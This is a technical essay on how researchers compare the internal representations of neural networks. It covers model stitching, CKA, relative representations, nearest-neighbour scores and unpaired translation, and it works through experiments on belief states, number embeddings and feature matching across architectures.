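To compare the insides of two networks, researchers usually give both the same inputs, record the activations at a chosen layer of each, and compute a score for how well the two sets match.

Researchers first have to decide which differences between the networks to ignore. A network's neurons have no natural order, so a test that compared the first neuron of one network with the first neuron of the other would find almost every pair of networks different. A test that allowed any translation between networks would find shared concepts too easily. The pixels of a photograph determine everything a network can compute from it, so by that standard the raw pixels would count as having the concept of a tree. Every test in use is a compromise between these extremes, and two tests can give opposite results for the same pair of networks.

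### Joining two networks

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, through a small trainable layer that is usually linear. If $B$ is the sender and $A$ the receiver, the hybrid computes

$$A_{>\ell}\big(s(B_{\le \ell}(x))\big),$$

where $B_{\le \ell}$ stands for the first $\ell$ layers of $B$, $A_{>\ell}$ for the layers of $A$ after the $\ell$-th, and $s$ for the stitching layer. Researchers keep all the weights of $A$ and $B$ fixed and train only $s$, typically to make the hybrid's answers correct. The stitching penalty is the hybrid's error minus the receiver's own error. A penalty near zero means that a simple translation of the sender's activations gives the receiver's late layers what they need for the task.

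The method comes from Lenc and Vedaldi's *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Their receiver was AlexNet, an early convolutional network that misclassified 43% of ImageNet test photographs. Replacing its early layers with another network's, without a stitching layer, raised the error above 99%. With a stitching layer, the error depended on where they joined the networks and what the sender had been trained on. When the sender had also been trained on ImageNet, the error was 43% if they joined the networks after the first convolutional layer, 46% after the fourth and 50% after the fifth. When the sender had been trained on photographs of places, the error was also 43% after the first layer, but 65% after the fifth.

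The networks in this experiment were all convolutional, with similar but not identical structures, so the experiment provides a small cross-architecture result. At the fifth layer, changing the training data did more damage than the differences in structure did.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) revived the method to choose between two views of training. In the "snowflakes" view, every successful network has its own incompatible internals. In the "Anna Karenina" view, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, successful networks end up with roughly the same internals. The results favoured the Anna Karenina view. Two networks of the same design, trained from different random weights, could be stitched at every layer with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error. This held for residual networks, a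 plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. Layers from a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled photographs could also replace those of one trained with labels, with at most about 5 points of extra error.

Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, whereas a symmetric similarity score can show only that they differ. When Bansal and colleagues put the early layers of a wide network into a narrow one, the narrow network improved, but putting the narrow network's early layers into the wide one did not help.

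Apart from these differences in width, both networks in every pair had the same architecture. The paper calls stitching across architectures "tricky" because it requires a careful choice of stitching layer. For convolutional networks, the researchers used a layer that applies one linear map at every position in the image, which assumes that both networks divide the image into the same positions. A transformer with a different grid of patches breaks that assumption even if it has all the same concepts. The best-known stitching results are therefore good evidence that starting weights and training methods matter little, but almost no evidence about the effect of architecture.

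In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) extended the method to layers of different shapes and networks of different architectures. Among small residual networks, they found that a late layer of the sender could often replace a much earlier layer of the receiver with high accuracy. If a successful stitch meant that two layers had similar representations, a layer near the output would have to resemble one near the input. The researchers suspect instead that the stitching layer produces activations that differ from those the receiver normally gets but lead to the same answers.

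Lenc and Vedaldi had already seen a related effect when they trained linear maps to compensate for turning pictures upside down. In the deeper layers, maps trained for correct labels reproduced the original activations less accurately than maps trained to match them, but gave much better classifications. A stitch trained on labels therefore tests usefulness for a task, and it can succeed without a close match between the activations.

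### Comparing tables of similarities

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no training. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing two networks' kernels, their tables of similarities between inputs. Let $X$ be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for the other network. After subtracting the mean from each column, linear CKA is

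$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two tables of similarities are proportional, and a score of 0 means that no direction in one network's activations correlates with any direction in the other's. The networks may have different numbers of neurons, but they must receive the same inputs.

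Suppose network A places three inputs at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Each column already has a mean of zero, and

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lVert X^\top X \rVert_F = \sqrt{10}.$$

Network B rotates the three points and doubles their distance from the origin. This makes every inner product between two inputs four times as large. The numerator is then $4 \times 10 = 40$, and the denominator is $\sqrt{10} \times 4\sqrt{10} = 40$, so CKA is 1.

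Network C stretches the first axis of A tenfold and leaves the second alone, giving $(10,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. Now

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 1 \\ 10 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 200 & 10 \\ 10 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and CKA is $505 / (\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{40204}) \approx 0.80$. Yet a linear stitching layer could translate C into A perfectly by dividing the first coordinate by ten.

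Whether this stretch is a real difference depends on what the test is for. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure that ignored both rotation and uneven stretching would have to ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation (counting reflections as rotations). Canonical correlation, which Nielsen and colleagues used, ignores all these maps and would give A and C a perfect score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) questions whether a measure should ignore them all, since batch normalization, a common network component, applies such a map and changes how a network behaves.

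There is good reason to ignore the stretch when testing for shared concepts. Roeder and colleagues' theorem allows two models with identical predictions to differ by such a stretch in their final layers, so their CKA could be well below 1 even though linear probes can read the same concepts from both. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks have different concepts. When Bansal and colleagues compared a network trained with labels to one trained without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%.

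High scores can mislead too. The formula weights each direction by the square of its variance, so a few strong directions can determine the result. Suppose two networks each have 100 uncorrelated directions and share only one of them, perhaps the overall brightness of the picture. If activations vary ten times as widely along that direction as along any other, its variance is 100 and each of the others has a variance of 1. CKA is then

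$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 99} \approx 0.99,$$

although the networks have nothing in common in the other 99 directions. A single input can have a similar effect if both networks place it very far from the rest, because its entries then dominate both tables.

Bansal and colleagues give two more examples. Adding a thousand random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, even though a stitching layer can discard them. Shuffling an image's pixels destroys the layout that a convolutional network relies on, but leaves CKA unchanged because reordering coordinates is a kind of rotation or reflection.

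CKA can still detect differences between architectures. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three tasks and found that their representations clustered by architecture. A variant of canonical correlation showed the same clusters, so uneven stretching probably does not fully explain them. This is evidence against the strongest claims of universality, at least for small recurrent networks, but clusters of similarity scores do not show which concepts differ.

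*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the alignment of two kernels can bound the error that remains after stitching, so good alignment can guarantee a good stitch. The example of networks A and C shows, however, that a perfect stitch does not guarantee perfect alignment.

### Describing inputs by their likeness to anchors

A traveller could describe a town's location by its distances from London, Paris and Rome without mentioning latitude or longitude. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, do much the same with a network's activations. They choose a fixed set of inputs $a_1, \dots, a_m$ as anchors and describe every other input $x$ by

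$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}), \dots, \cos(e_x, e_{a_m})\big),$$

where $e_x$ is the network's encoding of $x$ and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two encodings. These descriptions have one number per anchor, so they have the same length for every network. They also stay the same if a network rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales all its encodings.

In the three-point example, with the first two inputs as anchors, the third input's relative representation is $(-0.71, -0.71)$ in both A and B but $(-1.00, -0.10)$ in C. Relative representations are therefore sensitive to uneven stretching, as CKA is.

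Moschella and colleagues first tried the method on FastText and Word2Vec, two older systems that turn words into lists of numbers and were trained on different text. Across about 20,000 words, the two systems' encodings of the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, as one would expect from unrelated coordinate systems. The average rose to 0.86 after they re-described every word by its similarity to 300 randomly chosen anchor words.

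Relative representations also allow stitching without a trained stitching layer, which the paper calls zero-shot stitching. The researchers train a classifier on relative representations from one network, then give it relative representations from another network, using the same anchors. With four pretrained text transformers, a classifier that sorted questions by type scored 88 out of 100 on average with its own network and 76 with a different one. When the classifier used raw activations, it scored only 21 with a different network. All four networks were transformers, though, and two were versions of the same model.

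For images, the researchers compared more distant designs, using RexNet, a convolutional network, and three variants of the vision transformer (ViT), one of which begins with convolutional layers. A classifier trained on the base transformer's encodings of ImageNet scored 79 with that transformer's encodings, 45 and 48 with those of the other two transformers, and 31 with RexNet's. Guessing among the thousand categories would score about 0.1. On the easier task of sorting CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad groups, the base transformer's classifier scored 92 with that transformer's encodings and 77 with RexNet's.

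So a convolutional network and a transformer can arrange photographs similarly enough to share a classifier, without being trained to align. Performance still drops sharply for fine categories, but at least part of the drop isn't due to the difference between convolution and attention, since swapping one transformer for another also lowered the ImageNet classifier's performance by more than 30 points. RexNet was also the only network with more dimensions than there were anchors, so its descriptions may have lost more information. Moschella and colleagues suggest this is why classifiers trained on RexNet performed worst on other networks' encodings.

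### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured convergence with the mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour score. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give the procedure. Take a collection of $n$ inputs, called the gallery. For each input $i$, list the $k$ others that the first network encodes most similarly, $\mathcal{N}^a_k(i)$, and the $k$ that the second network encodes most similarly, $\mathcal{N}^b_k(i)$. The score for that input is the share of neighbours the lists have in common,

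$$s_i = \frac{\lvert \mathcal{N}^a_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^b_k(i) \rvert}{k},$$

and the score for the two networks is the average over all inputs. To compare a vision network with a language network, researchers use captioned pictures, giving the picture to one and the caption to the other.

The score stays the same as long as the lists of neighbours do. In the three-point example, the first two inputs are still each other's nearest neighbours after the tenfold stretch, while the third, which was equally close to both, is now closer to the second. The score is therefore less sensitive than CKA to a few strong directions, though a large enough stretch will change the neighbours too.

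Two unrelated networks would score about $k/n$ by chance, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours in a gallery of 1,024, the setting Huh and colleagues used. With that setting, Koepke and colleagues found a score of 0.135 between a vision network and a language network. The lists therefore shared between one and two of their ten neighbours on average, far more than expected by chance but still far from full agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that width and depth can also raise similarity scores between unrelated networks, although width affects neighbour scores much less than it affects CKA.

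The score also depends on the size of the gallery. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the gallery to 15 million captioned pictures, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A small gallery may contain only two pictures of cars, so each is the other's nearest neighbour in both networks. In a large gallery, the nearest neighbour in the vision network may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in the language network is a caption about the same model of car. The score stays stable if $k$ grows with the gallery so that the lists always contain 1% of the inputs. Scores for pairs of networks that work in the same medium also stayed stable in the larger gallery.

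Researchers can use the score's dependence on $k$ and $n$ to find the level of detail at which two networks agree. "Car" is a likely natural abstraction, and the two networks seem to share it, or at least to put cars together, but they disagree about which cars are most alike. A single score doesn't show this difference, so a claim that two networks have "similar representations" means little without the values of $k$ and $n$.

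### A successful stitch between colour and shape

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested a case much like the red apples and green pears. They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, so that a network could identify a digit by colour or by shape. They trained one network on images in which only colour predicted the label and another on images in which only shape did. Both did well on images where colour and shape agreed. The researchers then stitched the colour network to the shape network. On those same images, the hybrid was more accurate than the shape network alone at every layer they tried, which by the usual standard means that the two networks had compatible representations.

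Some information about shape might have survived in the colour network and passed through the stitching layer. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used plain patches of colour without digits. They stitched a network that had only received such patches to one trained on grey digits. They also trained and tested the stitching layer on the patches. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

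They then replaced the sender's activations with random noise arranged in clusters, one for each label. When they stitched this noise into an ImageNet classifier whose own accuracy was 76%, accuracy rose to 97% at the third of six joining points and 100% at the last three. Stitching between an ImageNet network and a network that recognised birdsong also succeeded, but only near the output.

The researchers favour clustering as the explanation. If the sender separates the inputs into ten tight groups whose centres point in linearly independent directions, a linear map can send each centre to any chosen point in the receiver's space. Training on the labels then finds a map that sends each group to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer, regardless of what the inputs in each group have in common. Stitching accuracy fell when the researchers blurred the clusters with more noise,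 which supports this explanation. They also stitched a network to itself so that it called every 7 an 8, and this worked especially well in the later layers.

Bansal and colleagues had tried to rule this out by stitching in an untrained network with random weights, and the stitching failed. But an untrained network doesn't sort its inputs into tidy groups, so this control doesn't rule out clustering. A failed stitch isn't conclusive either, because training may have missed a good translation that exists. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, a reply to the colour experiments, attributes the problem to the standard method ignoring each network's invariances, meaning the changes to an input that leave its activations the same. A network that relies on colour, unlike one that relies on shape, would treat a red 3 and a red 7 alike.

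The other tests have a similar weakness. Suppose one network puts all the red fruit in one tight cluster and all the green fruit in another, while a second network does the same with round and tapered fruit. On the original fruit photographs, these groupings are the same, so the two tables of similarities are proportional and CKA is 1. Apple anchors will be close to apples in both networks and pear anchors close to pears, so a classifier trained on one network should still work on the other. Smith and colleagues did not test CKA, but they cite earlier work that makes the same criticism of representational similarity analysis, a related method from neuroscience.

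A few green apples would distinguish the two networks. The choice of test inputs therefore matters at least as much as the choice of score, and the test should include inputs that fit one rival concept but not the other. These are easy to choose when the experimenter knows the rival concepts, but nobody knows which inputs to add for a concept that no human has thought of. Methods that first break activations into separate features, such as sparse autoencoders, could suggest some candidates.

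### Translation without paired examples

Every test so far relies on the experimenter to say which activations belong together. CKA and the neighbour score need matched inputs, relative representations need matched anchors, and a stitching layer needs labels. The colour experiments exploited this, because the stitching layer learned from the labels which patch of colour to treat as which digit.

Jha and colleagues (2025) translated between different models' text embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode whole passages, without paired examples. Koepke and colleagues cite this work as translation by cycle-consistency, a technique from computer vision for converting one kind of picture into another. In general, this means training one translator from the first network's space to the second's and another back, and requiring that a round trip return each encoding to its starting point. Any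 reversible scrambling would meet that requirement, so the translations must also be distributed like the second network's real encodings, with the same crowded and empty regions.

Such a translator can use only the overall arrangement of the encodings. In the three-point example, the points form a triangle with two equal sides. Someone given the unlabelled triangles of A and B could identify the third input but could not tell the first from the second, because swapping them leaves the triangle unchanged. Evenly spaced clusters of noise would be just as ambiguous. If unpaired translation matches passages correctly, the two networks must share an irregular arrangement that is distinctive enough to identify the passages, and the experimenter cannot have supplied the match by accident.

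That would be stronger evidence of shared structure than a good stitch. How much it bears on the challenge from architecture depends on how different the networks are, and text embedding models are usually transformers trained on similar material. Koepke and colleagues also object that results cited for convergence between media, including attempts to match images with text without paired examples, come from restricted settings and do not scale to realistic data.

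### What each test could establish

| Test | Differences it ignores | What a good score could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stitching | Any that the stitching layer can undo, and any that don't affect the task | The receiver's late layers can use the sender's activations for this task | Whether both networks rely on the same features |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling | The strongest directions arrange these inputs alike | Whether weaker directions also match |
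| Relative representations | Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling | The inputs lie at similar angles to the anchors, perhaps closely enough to exchange a classifier | Distinctions that the anchors do not capture |
| Mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour score | Anything that preserves the lists of neighbours | The networks group inputs alike at one level of detail | Finer distinctions, and what the neighbours have in common |
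| Unpaired translation | Any that the translator can undo | The arrangement alone identifies matching inputs | Whether the arrangement comes from the world or from similar training |

Even a perfect score on all five would leave open the philosophical question of what the networks' representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between networks does not settle this, using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever its owner sees a dog, and also when she sees a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes an error. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if that is what it represents, no error has occurred. Correlation alone is not enough to determine which interpretation is right. If a second brain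 has a state that occurs on exactly the same occasions, the puzzle applies to both.

The usual solution is to say that a state represents whatever it has the function of detecting. Classical versions of this view derive the function from evolutionary history, which would leave language models with no representations. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which a system can also acquire functions by learning from feedback. On this view, the content of a state depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, which none of the similarity scores measures. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence for convergence fits the claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, which is weaker than Huh and colleagues' claim.

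This is a sound objection to inferring the structure of reality from a similarity score. It weakens the natural abstractions hypothesis less, because the hypothesis requires that learners use the same summaries and could be true even if philosophers never agree on what makes a summary *about* something. The objection matters more for ontology identification, which aims to find the representation in a model that refers to apples.

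Adding green apples to the test solves only part of that problem. If a network's "apple" state fails to appear for a green apple, the state may represent red fruit, or it may represent apples and the network has misclassified this one. To tell these apart, researchers would have to trace which later parts of the network use the state, and for what. Landau and Keren recommend this kind of causal analysis.

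## What changes when only the architecture changes

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers train networks of different designs on the same data and examine their internal representations. This is easiest when they generated the data themselves, because they can work out beforehand what a perfect predictor would have to track. They can then compare each network with that known answer instead of relying on a similarity score between two networks that nobody fully understands.

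### Belief states

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers, LSTMs, GRUs (a simplified relative of the LSTM) and plain recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by four artificial processes. The simplest process, Mess3, is a machine with three hidden states. At each step the machine stays in its state or moves to another, then prints a, b or c. Each state prints one letter more often than the other two. An observer sees only the letters.

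Suppose the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then prints its current state's usual letter 60% of the time and each of the other letters 20% of the time. Before any letters arrive, each state has a probability of one third. If the first letter is a, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The machine may then change state, so they become 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. If the next letter is b, the observer multiplies these by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the chances of a b from each state, and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17.

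These three numbers are the observer's belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief state and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities for moving from one state to another while printing $x$, the new belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the denominator does the rescaling.

A perfect predictor needs nothing from the past except the belief state, since two histories that lead to the same belief state give the same probability to every possible future. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the belief state mediates between past and future. Because the three numbers add up to one, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible histories form a fractal pattern. A belief state halfway between two others in the triangle gives every future a probability halfway between theirs.

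Riechers and colleagues recorded each network's activations after every possible sequence of up to eight symbols (9,840 sequences for Mess3). They then fitted a single linear map, plus a constant, from the activations to the belief states. To check whether the map recovered the whole pattern, they compared the angles between pairs of recovered belief states with the angles between the true ones. The angles matched almost perfectly for both the transformer and the LSTM on the three processes they examined most closely, with an $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.00. Untrained networks with the same architecture gave poor fits, so the pattern came from training. Riechers and colleagues report that the GRUs and plain recurrent networks also learned the pattern.

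One of the other processes, Bloch Walk, produces sequences of four symbols that no machine with a finite number of hidden states can generate exactly. Repeatedly measuring one qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate them, and the observer's belief state is then a point in a disc, which takes only two numbers to describe. The networks ran on ordinary computers and received only the symbols, yet their activations mapped onto the disc. The fit was much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.56, for the obvious alternative, a model that predicts from the last three symbols and therefore has $4^3 = 64$ states. Even a finite quantum system can't generate another process, Moon, but it has a belief state with three coordinates, and the networks learned that too.

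This is good evidence for one part of the natural abstractions hypothesis, because quite different architectures learned the same compact summary. It also shows that networks can share a concept that people would be unlikely to think of, since few people would predict a string of four symbols by tracking a point in a disc.

The method supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that the architectures learn "essentially identical belief geometries". The linear map reduces 256 activations to two or three numbers and can undo any stretching, so two networks could both pass while differing in all the directions the map discards. For Mess3 and Bloch Walk, the probabilities of the next symbol already determine the belief state, so any network that predicts well must carry this information in some form. The experiment adds that the information is linearly readable. The fourth process is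 a harder test because it has only two symbols and its belief state has three free coordinates, so the next symbol's probability cannot determine the belief state. The paper reports that all four architectures passed this test too.

The networks were tiny, with four layers of 64 units, and each was trained from one random seed. The inputs were also only eight symbols long, whereas Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs start to differ on parity somewhere between 20 and 40 bits. The transformers used smaller batches on two of the four processes, so architecture was not quite the only thing that changed. Riechers and colleagues themselves expect the architectures to differ on unfamiliar data, because each does the updating differently.

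### How attention approximates the update

A recurrent network can follow the rule for belief states directly, by combining the old belief with the new letter and storing the result. A single attention layer can't, because it reads all the earlier letters at once and adds up a contribution from each. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what such a layer should compute instead and tests the prediction in small transformers trained on Mess3.

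Let $S_d$ be the hidden state at step $d$ and $z_s$ the letter at step $s$. The best that attention can do, on their account, is

$$r_d = \Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big].$$

This starts from the belief held before seeing any letters and adds a correction for each letter, as though no other letter had appeared. Letters further back get smaller corrections. In the version of Mess3 described above, one of those Piotrowski and colleagues used, each further step back multiplies a letter's correction by $1 - 3 \times 0.15 = 0.55$.

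The sum is often close to the true belief state but not equal to it. After a long run of a's, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.82 that the machine is in the state that usually prints a. The sum gives 0.93, because it counts each a as separate evidence even though neighbouring letters give much the same information about the state.

The trained transformers behaved much as the formula predicts. Attention weights depended almost entirely on how far back a letter was, and they decayed at the predicted rate. Just after the attention layer, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the pattern of sums, not the true belief pattern. The feed-forward layer then transformed this fractal into the true belief pattern. The formula fitted best when the letters were moderately informative about the states, and less well when they were highly informative.

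Architecture can also prevent the pattern from forming. If the machine moves to each of the other states with probability 0.4, the multiplier becomes $1 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.2$. Seeing an a one step ago is then evidence against the a-state, while seeing an a two steps ago is weak evidence for it. One attention head (a single copy of the attention operation) can't produce this alternation because attention weights can never be negative. When the multiplier was negative, transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the belief pattern and predicted worse. Transformers with two heads recovered the pattern by using one head for even distances and the other for odd ones, with opposite effects. A recurrent network can produce the alternation by multiplying its state by a negative number at each step.

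The single-head transformer learned as much of the belief state as its architecture allowed, rather than some unrelated concept. This is a mild version of the challenge from architecture, but the processes here are so simple that there may have been no serious alternative to learn.

Piotrowski and colleagues did not train recurrent networks alongside their transformers, so the difference between the two designs is predicted, not measured. If the prediction is right, a transformer and a recurrent network would represent different quantities just after the transformer's attention layer, but the same quantity in their final layers. The intermediate quantity in the transformer is specific to attention, but a researcher who knows how attention works can still derive it on paper.

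### The last digit of a number

No network can predict Mess3 well without the belief state. Ordinary text, however, has many regularities that a language model mostly doesn't need, and the choice of architecture seems to matter more for those.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for one such regularity in how language models represent numbers. A language model stores an embedding, a list of learned numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. With the tokenizer that Fu and colleagues used, each whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token. They treated the thousand embeddings as a signal running from 0 to 999 and took its Fourier transform, which splits a signal into repeating components. The power of the component with period $T$ is

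$$P(T) = \frac{1}{N} \Big\lVert \sum_n e(n) \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T} \Big\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N} \Big\lVert \sum_n e(n) \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T} \Big\rVert^2.$$

Here $e(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$, and the sums run over all $N = 1000$ numbers. A spike at $T = 10$ means some component of the embeddings repeats every ten numbers.

Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every language model examined, including transformers such as GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, state-space models such as Mamba, and a modern relative of the LSTM. Older systems that assign a fixed list of numbers to each word had the same spikes. So did a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

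Fu and colleagues call this agreement spectral convergence. They distinguish it from geometric convergence, which requires that a linear classifier can read a number's remainder from its embedding. For period 10, the remainder is simply the last digit. They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

where $T$ is again the period. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, and they report it as a percentage. A kappa of 85 at period 10 corresponds to naming the last digit correctly about 87% of the time.

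### Why a spike is not enough

Group the numbers by their remainder $r$, and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding in each group and $\mu$ the average over all the numbers. Fu and colleagues prove that the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics is

$$\Phi_T = \frac{N}{T} \sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2.$$

Some power at period $T$ is necessary, because without it the groups have identical averages and a linear classifier can do no better than chance. But the formula contains only the averages, while a classifier has to classify individual numbers, which may be scattered widely around them.

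Suppose the embedding of each of 1,000 numbers is a single value. The averages for the ten last digits are evenly spaced with a standard deviation of 0.3, and individual embeddings scatter randomly around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1. The differences between the averages then contribute $1000 \times 0.3^2 = 90$ units of power, spread unevenly over period 10 and its harmonics. About 29 of these units fall at period 10 itself, against a background of about 1, which would show as a clear spike on a graph. Yet the ten groups overlap almost completely, so the best possible classifier would identify the last digit only about 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The spectrum averages over a hundred numbers per group, which removes most of the scatter, while the classifier has to label each number from its own embedding alone.

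An LSTM had more spectral power at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but its ratio of between-group separation to within-group scatter, measured along the best direction, was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. Comparing only their spectra would have made the two networks look alike.

### Four designs and ten billion tokens

To find out what produces geometric convergence, Fu and colleagues trained several designs on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The transformer, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent network that updates its memory by a linear rule) each had just under 320 million parameters. The researchers trained each with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, which use different rules to turn gradients into weight changes. The table gives kappa for the last digit.

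| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78 | 70 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 | 80 |

All three designs made the last digit fairly easy to read. The best design depended on the optimizer, and changing the transformer's optimizer made a bigger difference (13 points) than switching to either of the other designs under the same optimizer. If either the transformer or Mamba-2 represents last digits more naturally, we can't tell which from this experiment.

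The LSTM, trained with AdamW, stayed at chance for every remainder. Reducing it from 12 layers to four made no difference. But with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer, kappa rose to 85 for telling odd numbers from even and to 39 for the last digit.

That repair suggests that recurrence was not the cause, and Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which are also recurrent, did well. A single component mattered more than the network's family, as in Teney and colleagues' experiments with activation functions. The LSTM also had only 232 million parameters and no normalization layers, so it differed from the others in several ways at once. Even word2vec, a much simpler method of turning words into lists of numbers, reached 29 on the same text. The plain LSTM probably learned little about numbers beyond how often each occurs, since its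 spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts. Its result therefore doesn't show that LSTMs are biased toward some other concept of number.

The classifier also read only the embeddings, which are the first stage of the network. An LSTM might still compute the last digit in a later layer. The result shows that the two designs store numbers differently, but it doesn't show that one of them lacks the concept of a last digit.

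### The same transformer on altered text

Fu and colleagues also retrained the transformer that had scored 85, keeping the architecture fixed and altering the text. In one version, they replaced every number with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, which preserved the frequencies but removed any connection between a number and its context. The spikes remained, but kappa fell to chance. In another version, they moved whole runs of numbers between documents, so that neighbouring numbers still made sense together but no longer fit the surrounding words. Kappa fell to 29.

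Restricting the context available to the transformer had milder effects. Kappa was 41 when the transformer could process each token with only one neighbour, and 72 when it used windows of 64 tokens. Kappa was 45 when the researchers divided the text into segments with at most one number each and let the transformer use only the words in the same segment.

Kappa could fall from 85 to zero when only the data changed, and could be left at zero when only the architecture changed. This counts against any simple version of the view that data override architecture. It fits the conditional view better, since the last digit became readable only when the text, the architecture and, to some extent, the optimizer were all favourable.

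Once those conditions hold, agreement can be very close. In eight published models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, kappa for the last digit was at least 99. Kappa for the remainder on division by 3 varied more. Of the two state-space models among the eight, one scored 99 and the other 49. These models had different training data and sizes, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture, but it shows how much two models from one family can differ.

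The periods come from human notation. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition problems written in different bases. In base 10, remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 became readable from the networks, and in base 15, remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15 did. In base 16, none did. The last digit is therefore a good example of a concept that networks share because they learn from the same human record, not because the world supplies it. *An Ontology of Representations* would predict this kind of sharing.

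The way the tokenizer split numbers also affected what the network learned. When the problems used numbers of up to nine digits and each token held three digits, every output token was a sum with the thousands dropped, so the network had to work with remainders. Both optimizers then led to nearly perfect scores. When every number fitted into one token, the task didn't require remainders, and the representations varied with the optimizer and the random seed.

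This may also explain why LSTMs did so well on belief states and so badly on last digits. Good prediction was impossible without tracking belief states, but only slightly worse without tracking last digits. Different architectures most reliably learn the same concept when the task requires it. The less a concept contributes to the task, the more its formation depends on architecture, optimizer and chance.

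### Mamba and a transformer, feature by feature

In both of these lines of work, the researchers knew which concept to look for. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer, Pythia-160M, with a state-space model, Mamba-130M, without choosing the concepts in advance. Both models were small even for 2024. They are reasonably well matched because they share a tokenizer and a training set.

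The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions,

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active. Training penalises activity, so only a few features are active on any one token, and people can often name what activates a given feature. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features for each layer. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

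The average correlation between best-matching features in Pythia and Mamba was 0.74. For comparison, the average was 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. So 0.19 of the 0.26 shortfall from a perfect correlation appears even when the network is identical. A new seed adds 0.05, and a new architecture adds only another 0.02. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched about as well in Mamba as in the second Pythia.

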